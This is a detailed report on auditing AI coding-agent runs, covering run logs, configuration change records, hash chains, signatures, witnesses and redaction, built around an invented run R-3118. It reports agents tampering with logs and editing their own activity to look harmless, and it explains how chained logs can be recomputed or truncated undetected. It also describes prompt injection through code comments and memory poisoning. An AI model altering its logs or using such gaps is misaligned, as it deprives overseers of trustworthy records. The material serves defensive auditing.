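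Kainan and Hershman warn that each of their methods captures only the calls that reach it, and that a missing session must not count as a pass. Sharif recommends a recorder independent of the agent for all but the lowest levels of trust, arguing that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That claim is too strong if the recorder belongs to the company under audit, which may have its own reasons to leave something out even if the agent can't interfere. A harness log combined with the log of the changed system is a good minimum, because auditors can use the harness log to understand the agent's actions and the system's log to find actions the harness log missed.

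### What the products record by default

GitLab, a platform that hosts code, records its agents' actions as audit events. For each session, a user with the right access can see the developer's prompt, the tools and MCP servers the agent used, the model and the project. The user can also download what GitLab calls an immutable copy, or stream the events to their company's security monitoring. The dashboard for these records is in beta for paying customers and is off by default.

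Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run on developers' own machines, and GitLab captures those sessions only after someone sets up the capture. For Claude Code, a setup command installs hooks. For Codex and Cursor, an extra option adds a background job that sends the sessions every 30 minutes. Until the job next runs, the only copy may be on the developer's machine, where the developer, and perhaps the agent, can change or delete it. A company relying on this setup should check that every developer has completed it. Otherwise, sessions from whole machines will be missing from a list that looks complete.

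On a machine without such an export, the auditor depends on whatever records the product keeps locally. The company should record the product's version and its logging and deletion settings at the time of the run, because these may have changed by the time of the audit.

GitHub's agentic workflows run agents as automated jobs on GitHub. GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* describes a command that downloads a run's files and logs and produces a report on the agent's tool use, failures of MCP servers, the items the run created and the internet domains that a firewall allowed or blocked. The firewall data is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own actions. The command can also compare two runs and list new domains, changes in tool calls and the commands each run used.

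Some sections of GitHub's report, such as the type of task, the "behavior fingerprint" and the recommendations, are analysis rather than records. The underlying files are better evidence, so the company should keep the whole download. It should also download the files early, because older runs often lack some of the usage data.

Neither GitLab's announcement nor GitHub's page gives a retention period. The dashboard's tiles display the past seven or 30 days, but the logs may be kept for a different period. Sharif recommends keeping records for at least twelve months for high-risk systems and six for others, but even twelve months is too short for a yearly audit. A company can set its own retention period, rather than rely on a vendor's default, by exporting every log to its own storage at the end of the run.

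### Five events from run R-3118

In the invented case, run R-3118 takes place on 15 January. The agent uses the account repair-agent and works on a branch, a line of changes separate from the main code. Pushing means uploading commits to the hosting platform. Each tool call below links the event before it to the event after it.

| Time (UTC) | Event | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Prompt | The maintainer's account starts the run under C-57 and asks for a fix for F-204 |
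| 14:06:31 to 14:06:32 | Edit of the download handler | Text of the edit; allowed by a standing rule; digests of the file before and after; no error |
| 14:08:50 to 14:09:48 | Run of the test script | Exact command; allowed by a standing rule; 212 tests passed; no error |
| 14:11:20 to 14:11:23 | Commit and push | Exact command; approved by the maintainer at 14:11:18; platform accepted commit 8d1f; no error |
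| 14:12:02 | End of run | The agent's closing message |

The auditor then asks the hosting platform for all pushes from repair-agent during these ten minutes. The platform's log lists two, at 14:09:12 and at 14:11:22.

The later push matches the run log because both contain commit 8d1f. The auditor can also use this push to compare the platform's clock with the log's. The platform's time for the push falls within the three-second logged call, so the two clocks agree to within about two seconds. The earlier push came 22 seconds after the test script started and 36 seconds before it finished, so the difference between the clocks is too small to explain why it appears during the script's run.

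At this point the auditor can conclude that the run log is an incomplete record of what happened under this account while the agent was working, but not that the agent ordered the earlier push or that anybody hid it. The test script may contain a push command, a child run or an unrelated run with the same account may have been active, a person may have used the account's key, or the hook may have missed a call.

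The platform's full entry for the earlier push should help narrow down its origin, since it should include the branch, commit, credential and network address. If the address is that of the machine where R-3118 ran, the test script and a missed call are the most likely explanations, and the auditor should read the version of the script that the agent ran. If the address is different, the auditor should look for other runs at that time, including any with R-3118 recorded as their parent, and ask who else held the key. In either case, the auditor must check whether the earlier commit is part of the history of 8d1f. If it is, pull request 881 may contain changes that cannot be explained from the logs.

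Suppose the script uploads its test report to a separate branch. The push was harmless, but it is still an exception if the company requires run logs to contain every push from an agent's account. The same script probably ran in many other runs, so the auditor should compare all the account's pushes in the audit period with all run logs before deciding how serious the gap is. The company could fix the cause by giving the script its own account.

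The opposite mismatch, where the run log records a push that the platform never received, would be more worrying. Either the push failed and the log wrongly records it as successful, or the entry is false.

### Reconstructing a run and repeating it

With a log like this, an auditor can follow R-3118 step by step and repeat part of it without the model. The log contains the text of the edit, so the auditor can apply it to the version of the handler from before the run. The digest of the resulting file should match both the digest in the log and the digest of the file in commit 8d1f. A match shows that the logged edit fully accounts for the change to that file. This check is possible only if the company kept the full tool-call arguments, not just their digests.

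Reconstructing what the model read before each reply is harder, because the harness may have shortened earlier text or added instructions that don't appear on the developer's screen. The log should therefore hold each request as the harness sent it.

The model's part of the run seldom repeats exactly, even at a temperature of zero. Some providers accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random choices, but OpenTelemetry says only that it makes the same result "more likely". Small chances of a difference also add up over a run. If each of 100 replies had a 99% chance of coming out the same, independently of the others, all 100 would match in only about 37% of repetitions (0.99^100). The provider may also have withdrawn the model. A repetition that ends differently is therefore no evidence that the log is false.

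### What logged reasoning can support

Many models write intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before they act. Kainan and Hershman include it as a separate event. Sharif allows only its digest, which an auditor can't read. Before relying on such text, the auditor should ask whether it is the model's original output or a summary the provider made afterwards.

Even the original reasoning text, like the closing message, may give an incomplete or wrong account of why the model took a particular action. The reasoning has some connection with the action, because the model reads it when generating the tool call. But the prompt, the files the model has read and the patterns from its training also affect that call, and the reasoning may not mention them.

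Suppose the invented agent had written at 14:05 that it would check the project's other file handlers for the same flaw. That would be evidence only of a plan. The auditor would then look for tool calls that opened those handlers, and for their results. If there were none, the log would not support a claim that the agent checked the handlers, however often the agent repeated the claim.

Reasoning can also point to evidence the auditor would otherwise miss. If the agent wrote that a comment in the code contained an instruction to skip the tests, the auditor should look for that comment and find out who added it. A lack of suspicious reasoning is much weaker evidence, since a hostile instruction can influence a model that never writes about it.

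Kainan and Hershman suggest that a second model could read the logs and judge whether the agent kept to its task and to company policy. They acknowledge that this model can also be wrong. If it considers the agent's stated reasons, it may also accept a plausible explanation for an action that broke the rules. For an audit, its verdict should cite the tool calls and results it is based on, so that a person can check them.

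## Change logs for prompts, models, tools and permissions

The log of the invented run R-3118 lists its configuration only as C-57. An auditor has to look up C-57 in a separate record to find out what instructions the agent had and what it could do without asking. That record has to show C-57 as it was on 15 January, even if the company has changed it since.

An agent can behave differently from one week to the next even if its user has changed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its coding agent in March and April 2026. On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the harness discard the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. On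 16 April, it added a line limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model. Users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by 20 April, and developers who called its models directly were unaffected.

A customer who logged only the model's name would have no record of any of this. The harness version and the event times would help a lot more. A run on a version with the bug may have lost reasoning if it included a pause of more than an hour, and almost certainly didn't otherwise.

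### What needs a version

The manifest should contain the full text of short items, and a version and digest for programs. The values below are invented.

| Item | What to record | Configuration manifest C-57 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Full text and digest | Repair prompt, version 14 |
| Repository instruction files | Path and digest of each file the harness loads | AGENTS.md, digest 51c0 |
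| Model | Provider and exact identifier | Example AI, model-x-2025-11-04 |
| Sampling settings | Values actually sent, including defaults | Temperature 1, reasoning effort high |
| Tools | Name, version and description of each | File editor 3.1, command line 2.4, ticket reader 1.9 |
| Permissions | Account, folders, network access | repair-agent; writes in the project folder; pushes to branches; cannot merge |
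| Harness | Version and digest of the installed program | 6.2.0, digest e77a |
| Automatic approval rules | Calls that need no decision from a person | Edits in the project folder; the test script |
| Memory from earlier runs | Digest of the stored notes, or "off" | Off |

The change log needs the actual values of sampling settings, because an entry of "default" becomes ambiguous if the vendor changes the default. Tool descriptions need a version because the model uses them to choose a tool, and rewording one can change that choice even if the tool itself stays the same.

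Repository instruction files are easy to overlook. They sit next to the code, and anyone who can change the code can usually change them too. Other project files can affect an agent just as much. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon's coding assistant. Once a user had chosen to trust a malicious project, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files.

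An instruction is also weaker than a permission. If AGENTS.md contains a rule against editing the release script, the model may still try, and only a permission can stop it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in such instruction files had no matching control in the harness. They therefore want the harness to record which control, if any, enforces each rule. They also cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could see, but none checked the arguments of individual calls by default. An auditor therefore learns very little from an entry that allows "command line" unless it also records the limits on what the agent may run.

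### From proposal to deployment

In the invented company, C-57 differs from C-56 by one line, which lets the agent run the test script without asking. The change record contains the following:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Manifests | C-56 replaced by C-57 |
| Exact difference | Test script added to the automatic approval rules |
| Proposal | A developer, 8 January; approval requests were delaying runs |
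| Test | 40 past flaws, five runs each; 161 of 200 runs succeeded under C-56, 158 of 200 under C-57 |
| Approval | Security lead, 12 January, 09:10 UTC |
| Time in force | 12 January, 09:30 UTC, to 20 January, 16:00 UTC |
| Scope | All machines that run repair-agent |
| Way back | C-56, with copies of all its files |

The developer writes the proposal as an exact difference between two manifests, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for what changed. The company then runs both configurations several times on each task in a fixed set with known answers.

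The test in the table can detect only large effects. If all runs are independent, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a gap of 1.5 points neither shows a decline nor rules one out. The company would need about 1,500 runs of each configuration for a fall from 80% to 77% to be twice the standard error. Anthropic had this problem with its 25-word limit. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic found a 3% drop in one evaluation only when it ran a broader set after the complaints.

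The test also has to measure what the change affects. The invented company counted successful repairs, but a new approval rule mainly affects what the agent can do unsupervised. Counting pushes, network connections and refused calls would have been more useful. If the test script made the unexplained push at 14:09:12, the company would probably have seen it in such a count before the security lead approved C-57. The rule also approves the script by name, so it covers anything somebody later adds to that file. Adding the script's digest to the rule would prevent this.

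Someone other than the proposer approves the change, as SOC 2 auditors would expect. The company then deploys it and records the time in UTC. To undo the change, the company deploys C-56 again and writes another change record. This works only while the provider still offers the old model, and it doesn't undo patches that agents wrote under C-57. The company can find those patches by searching all run logs for C-57, then decide which ones to review again.

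### Changes that bypassed review

xAI's chatbot Grok is a documented case of an unapproved prompt change that affected the public. On 14 May 2025 at about 3:15 a.m. PST, according to the company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then kept talking about "white genocide", as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports.

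xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one had circumvented it, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The company didn't disclose who that was. It promised new checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's prompts. Engadget also mentions a change in February 2025 that an xAI co-founder blamed on an employee who had acted without approval. A written procedure is therefore weak evidence unless the system that serves the prompt also rejects unapproved versions.

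xAI's account of the incident gives a start time but no end time, so an auditor can't tell from it which replies the change affected. The start time is also uncertain by an hour, because California was on daylight saving time in May and xAI may have written "PST" when it meant local time.

The Amazon Q case of July 2025 was a near miss. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an attacker used an access token with too many rights to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository. The release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. According to AWS, a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS calls the addition code, not a prompt, but the description in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* adds that it was designed to call the Q Developer command-line program.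 AWS also published the digest of version 1.84.0, so a company that keeps harness digests in its manifests could have searched for it and found every affected run.

### One log for changes and decisions

In both cases an auditor would want to compare the change with the decision that authorised it, or find that there was none. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording changes and decisions in a single log. It covers a model's whole life, including training data, the choice of base model, adaptation, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and incidents. A company that only configures another company's model would still log its prompts, tools and safety rules as versioned items, each with a time and a responsible person.

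Software writes the technical events. For example, `DeploymentCompleted` records that a version went live, `RolloutChanged` records that more or fewer users now get it, and `ServingConfigChanged` records that someone changed a prompt, sampling setting or tool. People write three other types of event. An `Approval` authorises something, a `RiskWaiver` allows a limited departure from a control, and an `Attestation` is a statement, for instance that an evaluation is complete. Each of these three events has an owner, a reason, a scope, any conditions and references to supporting documents.

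The reference design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters turn steps in existing software into events, and a command-line form collects human decisions. The store layer appends each event to a log with a digest that depends on the previous event. The use layer lets auditors check the digests, filter by model or deployment, compare versions and export extracts. All events share core fields for their identifier, time and type, the system and actor, the model, data set and deployment, further details, and the two digests. A signature is optional. An industry can add stricter rules, such as requiring an approval before any completed deployment. Software could then flag the invented C-57 if the security lead's approval were missing.

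Ojewale and colleagues have built a small open-source Python library to show that the design is feasible, and illustrate it with two imagined cases, a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant. They haven't tested whether auditors reach better conclusions with the library. Its built-in emitters cover training, data sets and web services, so a company that runs coding agents would have to use its own scripts to log most configuration changes. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that the order of events does not establish causation.

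The core fields don't include one for the run. For coding agents, the simplest solution is to use the manifest's identifier as the deployment identifier and record it in every run log.

### Joining run R-3118 to C-57

An auditor could use the change record to identify C-57 as the manifest in force when R-3118 started, at 14:02:07 on 15 January, assuming that the deployment reached every machine at once. Anthropic's three changes each reached a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, so the time alone would not have shown which customers had which version.

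The harness should therefore compute the manifest from what it has loaded and record the manifest's identifier and digest in the first event of the run. The auditor checks that this digest matches the approved copy of C-57, that the run took place while C-57 was in force, and that the requests in the run log contain the approved system prompt, model and tools. If AGENTS.md on the agent's branch differs from the approved version, its digest won't match, and the company can set the harness not to start in that case.

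If the system prompt changes during a run, the model receives the new prompt starting with the next request, along with replies it generated under the old one. The log needs an event that records the time of the change, the old and new manifest identifiers, and the first request affected. The auditor judges each tool call by the manifest in effect for the request that produced it.

Approval rules can change during a run too. Suppose the invented company had withdrawn automatic approval of the test script at 14:07. The agent started the script at 14:08:50 under a standing rule. If the harness reads its rules before every call, the entry for that call is an exception. If it loads them once at the start of the run, C-57 still applied and the entry is correct. A company can avoid the question by letting each run finish under its original manifest and stopping runs when a change is urgent.

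Instructions can also disappear without anyone changing them. When a conversation becomes too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average 17% of the user's constraints. An auditor should check that a constraint was still in the request that preceded the action in question, not just in the opening prompt.

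### Changes outside the customer's control

In four situations, a complete manifest is still not enough.

| Situation | What the customer can record | What only the provider or server operator knows |
|---|---|---|
| A model name that moves to newer versions | The name requested, the name in each response, notices of changes | The exact build behind the name at each moment, if the response doesn't identify it |
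| A change on the provider's side | Time and identifier of each request, warnings, results of a regular test | Versions of routers, safety filters and sampling software |
| Instructions fetched during a run | The text received, its source, time and digest | Who changed the text, and whether others received a different one |
| Memory that the agent writes | Every write and recall, with copies before and after the run | Earlier contents and deletions, if the provider hosts the memory and offers no export |

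An alias is a name that points to another model version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four updates to the alias `chat-latest` between 5 May and 6 August. OpenAI recommends a specific model for production instead. Google switches its "latest" aliases with every new release of a model variant and gives two weeks' notice by email, so a company that uses these aliases should keep the emails with its change records.

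A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. In Google Cloud's *Model versions*, `gemini-2.5-pro` is both an automatically updated alias and the stable version it points to. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists `claude-sonnet-4-6` as a fixed version, although its name has no date, and the similar `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias. The company should save a copy of the provider's documentation when it approves a manifest, because it can be hard to find out later when an alias began pointing to a version. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a customer asked when `gpt-4o` had begun pointing to a certain version, and one reply listed the aliases' targets without start dates.

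Behaviour can change even under a fixed model name. Anthropic doesn't change the model behind such a name, but it may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI kept the name GPT-5.4 when it corrected a bug in how the model processed images. A customer can repeat a small test every day to detect such changes, but it will miss small effects.

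In security repair, a request to reproduce a flaw can look like preparation for an attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned users of GPT-5.3-Codex that automated checks might reroute such requests to GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, reports that an on-screen notice and the response's model field both show the switch, and that repeated flags can cause all of an account's requests to be rerouted. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may instead hold a request for additional checks and offer a retry with a faster, possibly less capable model. Because the model can change in the middle of a repair, the log needs to include the model's name for every response rather than once per run.

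Fetched instructions include web pages, tickets and the tool descriptions that an MCP server sends when the harness connects. An address in the manifest can't replace the text, because the page at that address can change. The company can copy the instructions it relies on into its own repository and review them there, which also protects it against the loss of a hosted service. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it was retiring its reusable prompt objects, so if a manifest contains only the identifier of such an object, the prompt may soon be impossible to retrieve.

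With memory switched on, one run can change the next run's instructions without anyone proposing or approving the change. Shah and Kathrotia cite an attack in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the hostile instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites. Even without an attacker, software that merges old notes may keep a claim but drop the limits on its use. Another study they cite found this in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. A note that a maintainer allowed the agent to skip slow tests on one branch could become a general rule to skip them.

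Shah and Kathrotia want every memory write to include its sources, its writer and the result of any check, and every later run to log digests of the notes it recalls. They tested their full set of records, which also covers summaries, approvals and other transfers of information, on 120 runs with deliberate faults. The step that caused the fault could be traced in 98.3% of runs with the full records, 48.3% without the links between each piece of text and its sources, and 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. They chose faults that their records were designed to catch, so the rate for real failures is likely to be lower. An agent that repairs security flaws is easier to audit with memory switched off, as in C-57. A company that needs memory can treat the notes like an instruction file and have a person approve each change before another run reads it.

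## Protecting the records from alteration and loss

Run logs, manifests and approvals are useful to an auditor only if nobody could have changed them unnoticed after the run. The most basic protection is to keep the log store, and the key that signs the log, outside the agent's permissions. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in a July 2026 cyber evaluation tried to tamper with logs. Callahan, writing for Forkast, reports that an agent in another test edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

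In the invented case, the repair-agent account can write anywhere in the project folder, so neither the log nor the signing key should be stored there. The harness should instead send each record to a logging service on another machine, and that service should add the record to the log and sign it. The harness also needs its own operating-system account, because commands run under the harness's account could use its credentials to send false records.

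Two recent designs follow this rule. *aiAuthZ* (2026) checks agents' permissions on a separate machine and stores no keys on the agent's machine. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for investigating agents in which the programs that record each action keep their signing keys in a protected area of the processor.

These measures protect the log from the agent but not from an administrator who can rewrite the store. Shah and Kathrotia exclude that case from their design, but an auditor has to consider it.

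### Append-only storage and digests

Append-only storage accepts new records but refuses changes and deletions, often until a date the company sets in advance. It prevents tampering but leaves the auditor no proof that the records are unchanged. The auditor therefore has to examine the settings to see who can switch the protection off, who can close the whole storage account, and whether the lock covers the full audit period.

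An auditor can use digests to check whether a log has changed. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a record of any length into a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same digest. If a log's digest in February matches the one the auditor got in January, the log is the same. But the digest doesn't identify who wrote the log, and anyone who can change both the log and the stored digest can make them match again.

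Programs can write the same record in several ways, for example with its fields in a different order, and each version has a different digest. A log format must therefore specify exactly how programs write a record before they compute its digest. Otherwise, a harmless software update that changes how records are written could look like tampering.

### A chain of four records

A hash chain links the records by including each record's digest in the computation of the next. *aiAuthZ* uses this formula:

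hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record at position i, hᵢ is its digest, and ‖ means concatenation. The first record uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous digest.

The table applies the formula to the invented run R-3118, simplified to four records, with invented digests shortened to four characters. In the third column, somebody changes only the text of the edit. In the fourth, somebody deletes the record of the test script, perhaps to hide where the unexplained push at 14:09:12 came from, and recomputes the digests of the records after it.

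| Position | Original log | Record 2 edited | Record 3 deleted, rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt, 3a91 | Prompt, 3a91 | Prompt, 3a91 |
| 2 | Edit of the handler, c07e | Altered edit, c07e | Edit of the handler, c07e |
| 3 | Test script, 5d28 | Test script, 5d28 | Push, 7f10 |
| 4 | Push, e6b4 | Push, e6b4 | |
| Check of the chain | Passes | Fails at record 2 | Passes |

The edit breaks the chain because the altered text gives a different digest, say 91f3, where the log has c07e. If the forger replaces c07e with 91f3, the check fails at record 3 instead, because that record's digest, 5d28, depends on c07e. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute every digest to the end of the log.

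That takes a fraction of a second, and the formula contains no secret. The shortened log in the last column is a valid chain of three records. Removing records from the end requires no recomputation, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for agents that design genomes, points out. A secret key in the formula would stop a forger who can write to the log but doesn't have the key. The company could still forge records, because it has both the key and write access.

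### Signatures and trusted timestamps

The logging service signs a log by combining the log's latest digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. A signature does not prove that the log is complete or true. If the harness records "212 tests passed" when three tests failed, the signature on that record is still valid. If the company shortens the chain, it can sign the shortened version as easily as the original. An auditor should therefore find out who can use the key and how long they have had access to it.

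Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale is useful for comparing software, but it is misleading if the auditor's main concern is tampering by the company itself. When an outsider holds the latest digest of an unsigned chain, that chain is better evidence against such tampering than a signed chain that never left the company's servers.

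With a trusted timestamp, an outside service confirms when a log existed. Under RFC 3161, the usual standard, the company sends a digest of the log to a timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The service never receives the log itself. A timestamp of 14:13 on 15 January for the digest e6b4 proves that the four-record log existed by then. If somebody shortened the log a year later, its digest would change, and the new digest could only be timestamped with the later date.

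A timestamp doesn't show when the events in the log happened, or that the log was the only version. A company could get timestamps for a full log and a shortened one on the same afternoon and later present whichever suits it.

### Transparency logs and witnesses

A company that has to publish its digests will find it harder to keep two versions of its records. It can publish the digests in a transparency log, an append-only list that anyone can read and check. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, lists the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. These logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. A program computes a digest for every pair of entries, then for every pair of those digests, and so on until one digest, the root, covers every entry. The log's operator needs to supply only about 20 digests to prove that a particular entry is among a million.

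The operator could still show different lists to different readers. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing the records of agent runs, deals with this "split view" by having several independent parties sign each root before anyone accepts it. A transparency log that the audited company runs is much weaker because an auditor still has to trust the company, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes.

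A simpler solution is to have a witness, a party outside the operator's control such as a customer or an audit firm, keep a copy of the log's length and latest digest. In the invented case, the witness receives "4 records, e6b4" at 14:13 on 15 January. Thirteen months later, the company gives the auditor a log of three records that ends in 7f10. The chain is valid, but neither the length nor the digest matches the witness's copy, which reveals the deletion. If the forger had replaced the record instead, the log would still have four records but a different digest. If the log had grown to 900 records, the auditor would compare the digest at position 4 with the witness's copy.

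A witness can't restore a missing record or show what it contained. It also can't detect changes made to new records before it receives their numbers. If it gets new numbers only on the hour, somebody could rewrite the log of R-3118 undetected between 14:12, when the run ended, and 15:00. The company should send the numbers at the end of every run, and also during long ones. The auditor should get them directly from the witness and look for unusual delays between them.

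An IETF Internet-Draft gives the witness a more active role. The witness checks that each new state of the log extends the previous one, signs the new state, and publishes the signature where the log's operator can't change it.

### Actions that never reached the log

In the invented run, the harness did not record the push at 14:09:12. A hash chain, a signature, a timestamp and a witness would all have verified the log despite the missing entry.

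Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a company claims that its agent sent only emails that a person had approved. In one history, the claim is true and the log lists every email. In another, the agent also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, with the same valid signatures and digests at the witness, so no check of the log alone can establish that the claim is true.

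The auditor needs a record from another system that every email has to pass through. In Zhao's constructed example, a signed and chained log contains three emails, while the company's mail gateway lists four. One proven exception refutes the company's claim, but confirming the claim takes an independent record that would have revealed any exception. The hosting platform provides such a record for pushes, and the auditor of R-3118 used it to find the push at 14:09:12.

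Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the same problem on real software. They gave the coding harness aider a hash chain over its own log and made it write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed the check every time. A separate program wrote a second log from the traffic between the harness and the model, and this log exposed all 28 false logs.

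Logs also lose content without anyone tampering with them. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that this problem or one other had left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although none of the logs looked incomplete. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

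In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparing the two logs before starting 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. In the unaltered logs, the only discrepancies it reported were real omissions by SWE-agent. The test covered few harnesses, and its tasks took at most seven minutes, so longer repairs may be harder to check. The method requires all traffic to pass through the second recorder, so they blocked every other network connection.

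Numbering records lets an auditor detect losses between the recorder and the store. In *HANSARD*, each recorder numbers its entries, so if number 17 never arrives, the auditor can see the gap. An action that bypasses the recorder doesn't get a number, so it leaves no gap.

### What tests of these protections measured

Chaining and signing agents' records are established techniques, as IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), one of several competing drafts for such records, acknowledges. Two groups have measured the overhead these techniques add and what else they require.

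Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects for security flaws. The scanner reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of all findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues use these results as indirect evidence about how well the projects protect their logs, since software with such flaws is unlikely to produce records that an auditor can trust.

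In their second test, a program called Aegis intercepted each tool call, checked it against a policy and wrote a signed, chained record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, which is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to reply. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

The third test concerned missing logs. Nian and colleagues hid a statistical signal in the text that each agent generated, so that an auditor with the right key could later tell which agent wrote what. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. When they removed all names from the output, the method scored only 22% to 24% on a separate measure of attribution to agents, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. A company has to build the signal in before the run, and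 the method can't replace a log because it can't restore the output of commands, which the model didn't write.

Nian and colleagues built all the tools in these tests themselves and did not fully audit any system. Forty-eight attacks are also too few to establish how well Aegis would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured the protections one layer at a time. Its recorder chains all records and combines every 100 into a batch with a Merkle root. It then chains the roots and publishes them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. A run with a thousand events would therefore need about half a megabyte, excluding the full text of prompts and results.

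They then changed a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last record because no later digest depends on that record. Adding the batches detected those changes too. When the company kept two complete versions of the log, only the published roots revealed the duplication.

The nine-out-of-ten result may overstate how well the chain protects the records. The simulated forger must have left the later digests unchanged, because a recomputed chain would have passed the check. A company that wanted to deceive its auditor would recompute them, and the auditor would then depend entirely on the published roots.

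Most of the data was synthetic, and the rest was 38 events from five SWE-agent runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test their recorder against cheaper alternatives such as a timestamping service. They estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it, assuming fixed prices. They judge that a chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or transparency log may be better when both sides have agreed on it in advance. A blockchain is useful mainly in disputes between organisations that have no such agreement. The invented company already knows who its auditor is, so it has little need for a blockchain.

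### A small working example

*halo-record*, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, combines a hash chain with a witness. It records tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals, one per line. To compute a record's digest, it adds the previous record's digest to the record, writes the result in a standard form and applies SHA-256. The first record uses 64 zeros as its previous digest. One command checks the log by recomputing the whole chain, and another gives a witness the number of records and the latest digest. Users can delete a line from a sample log and see the check fail.

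The package's documentation warns that a company can delete the records of a bad day and recompute the chain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that Kuan intends to fund the project with a paid witness service. He therefore benefits from the warning, but it is correct. A user can also keep the witness's numbers in a local file, but if that file is on the same machine as the log, anyone who can rewrite the log can also rewrite the file.

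For software repair, *halo-record* has two further limits. It connects to Claude Code through a hook that runs after each tool call, so it would probably miss calls that the harness refused. It also replaces arguments with digests and short summaries, so an auditor could reapply a logged edit only if the company kept the full text elsewhere. According to Help Net Security, its users in August 2026 were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

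### Secrets and personal data

An agent that repairs software may read configuration files with passwords, test data with customers' names, and error messages that contain both. All of this can end up in the log. If the log is kept in storage where nobody can change it for two years, the company can't remove a password it finds there a week later, so it has to replace the password in every system that uses it.

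Redacting passwords and personal data before signing the log keeps them out of it. *halo-record* does this by searching for common patterns. Pattern matching misses unusual formats, such as a password in the middle of a sentence, and can remove text that an auditor needs. The log should therefore mark each removal and name the rule that triggered it, although the auditor still can't check whether the missing text was a password.

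Redacting a record after it is signed looks like tampering, because the digest no longer matches. To avoid this, a company can put only a digest of the text in the chain and store the encrypted text separately, as *aiAuthZ* does. When the retention period ends, *aiAuthZ* deletes the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds a record of the deletion to the chain. The digests remain, so the chain still passes the check. An auditor can confirm that an entry existed and what the decision was, but can no longer read the arguments.

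Someone who has a digest can work out the original text if it is easy to guess. A six-digit code has only a million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can try them all in seconds to find the one that matches. Names, email addresses and common passwords are also easy to guess. The digests of arguments in *halo-record* have the same weakness. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed digests for identifiers, because nobody can test guesses without the key. For longer text, a company can add a long random value before computing the digest, store it with the text and delete both together.

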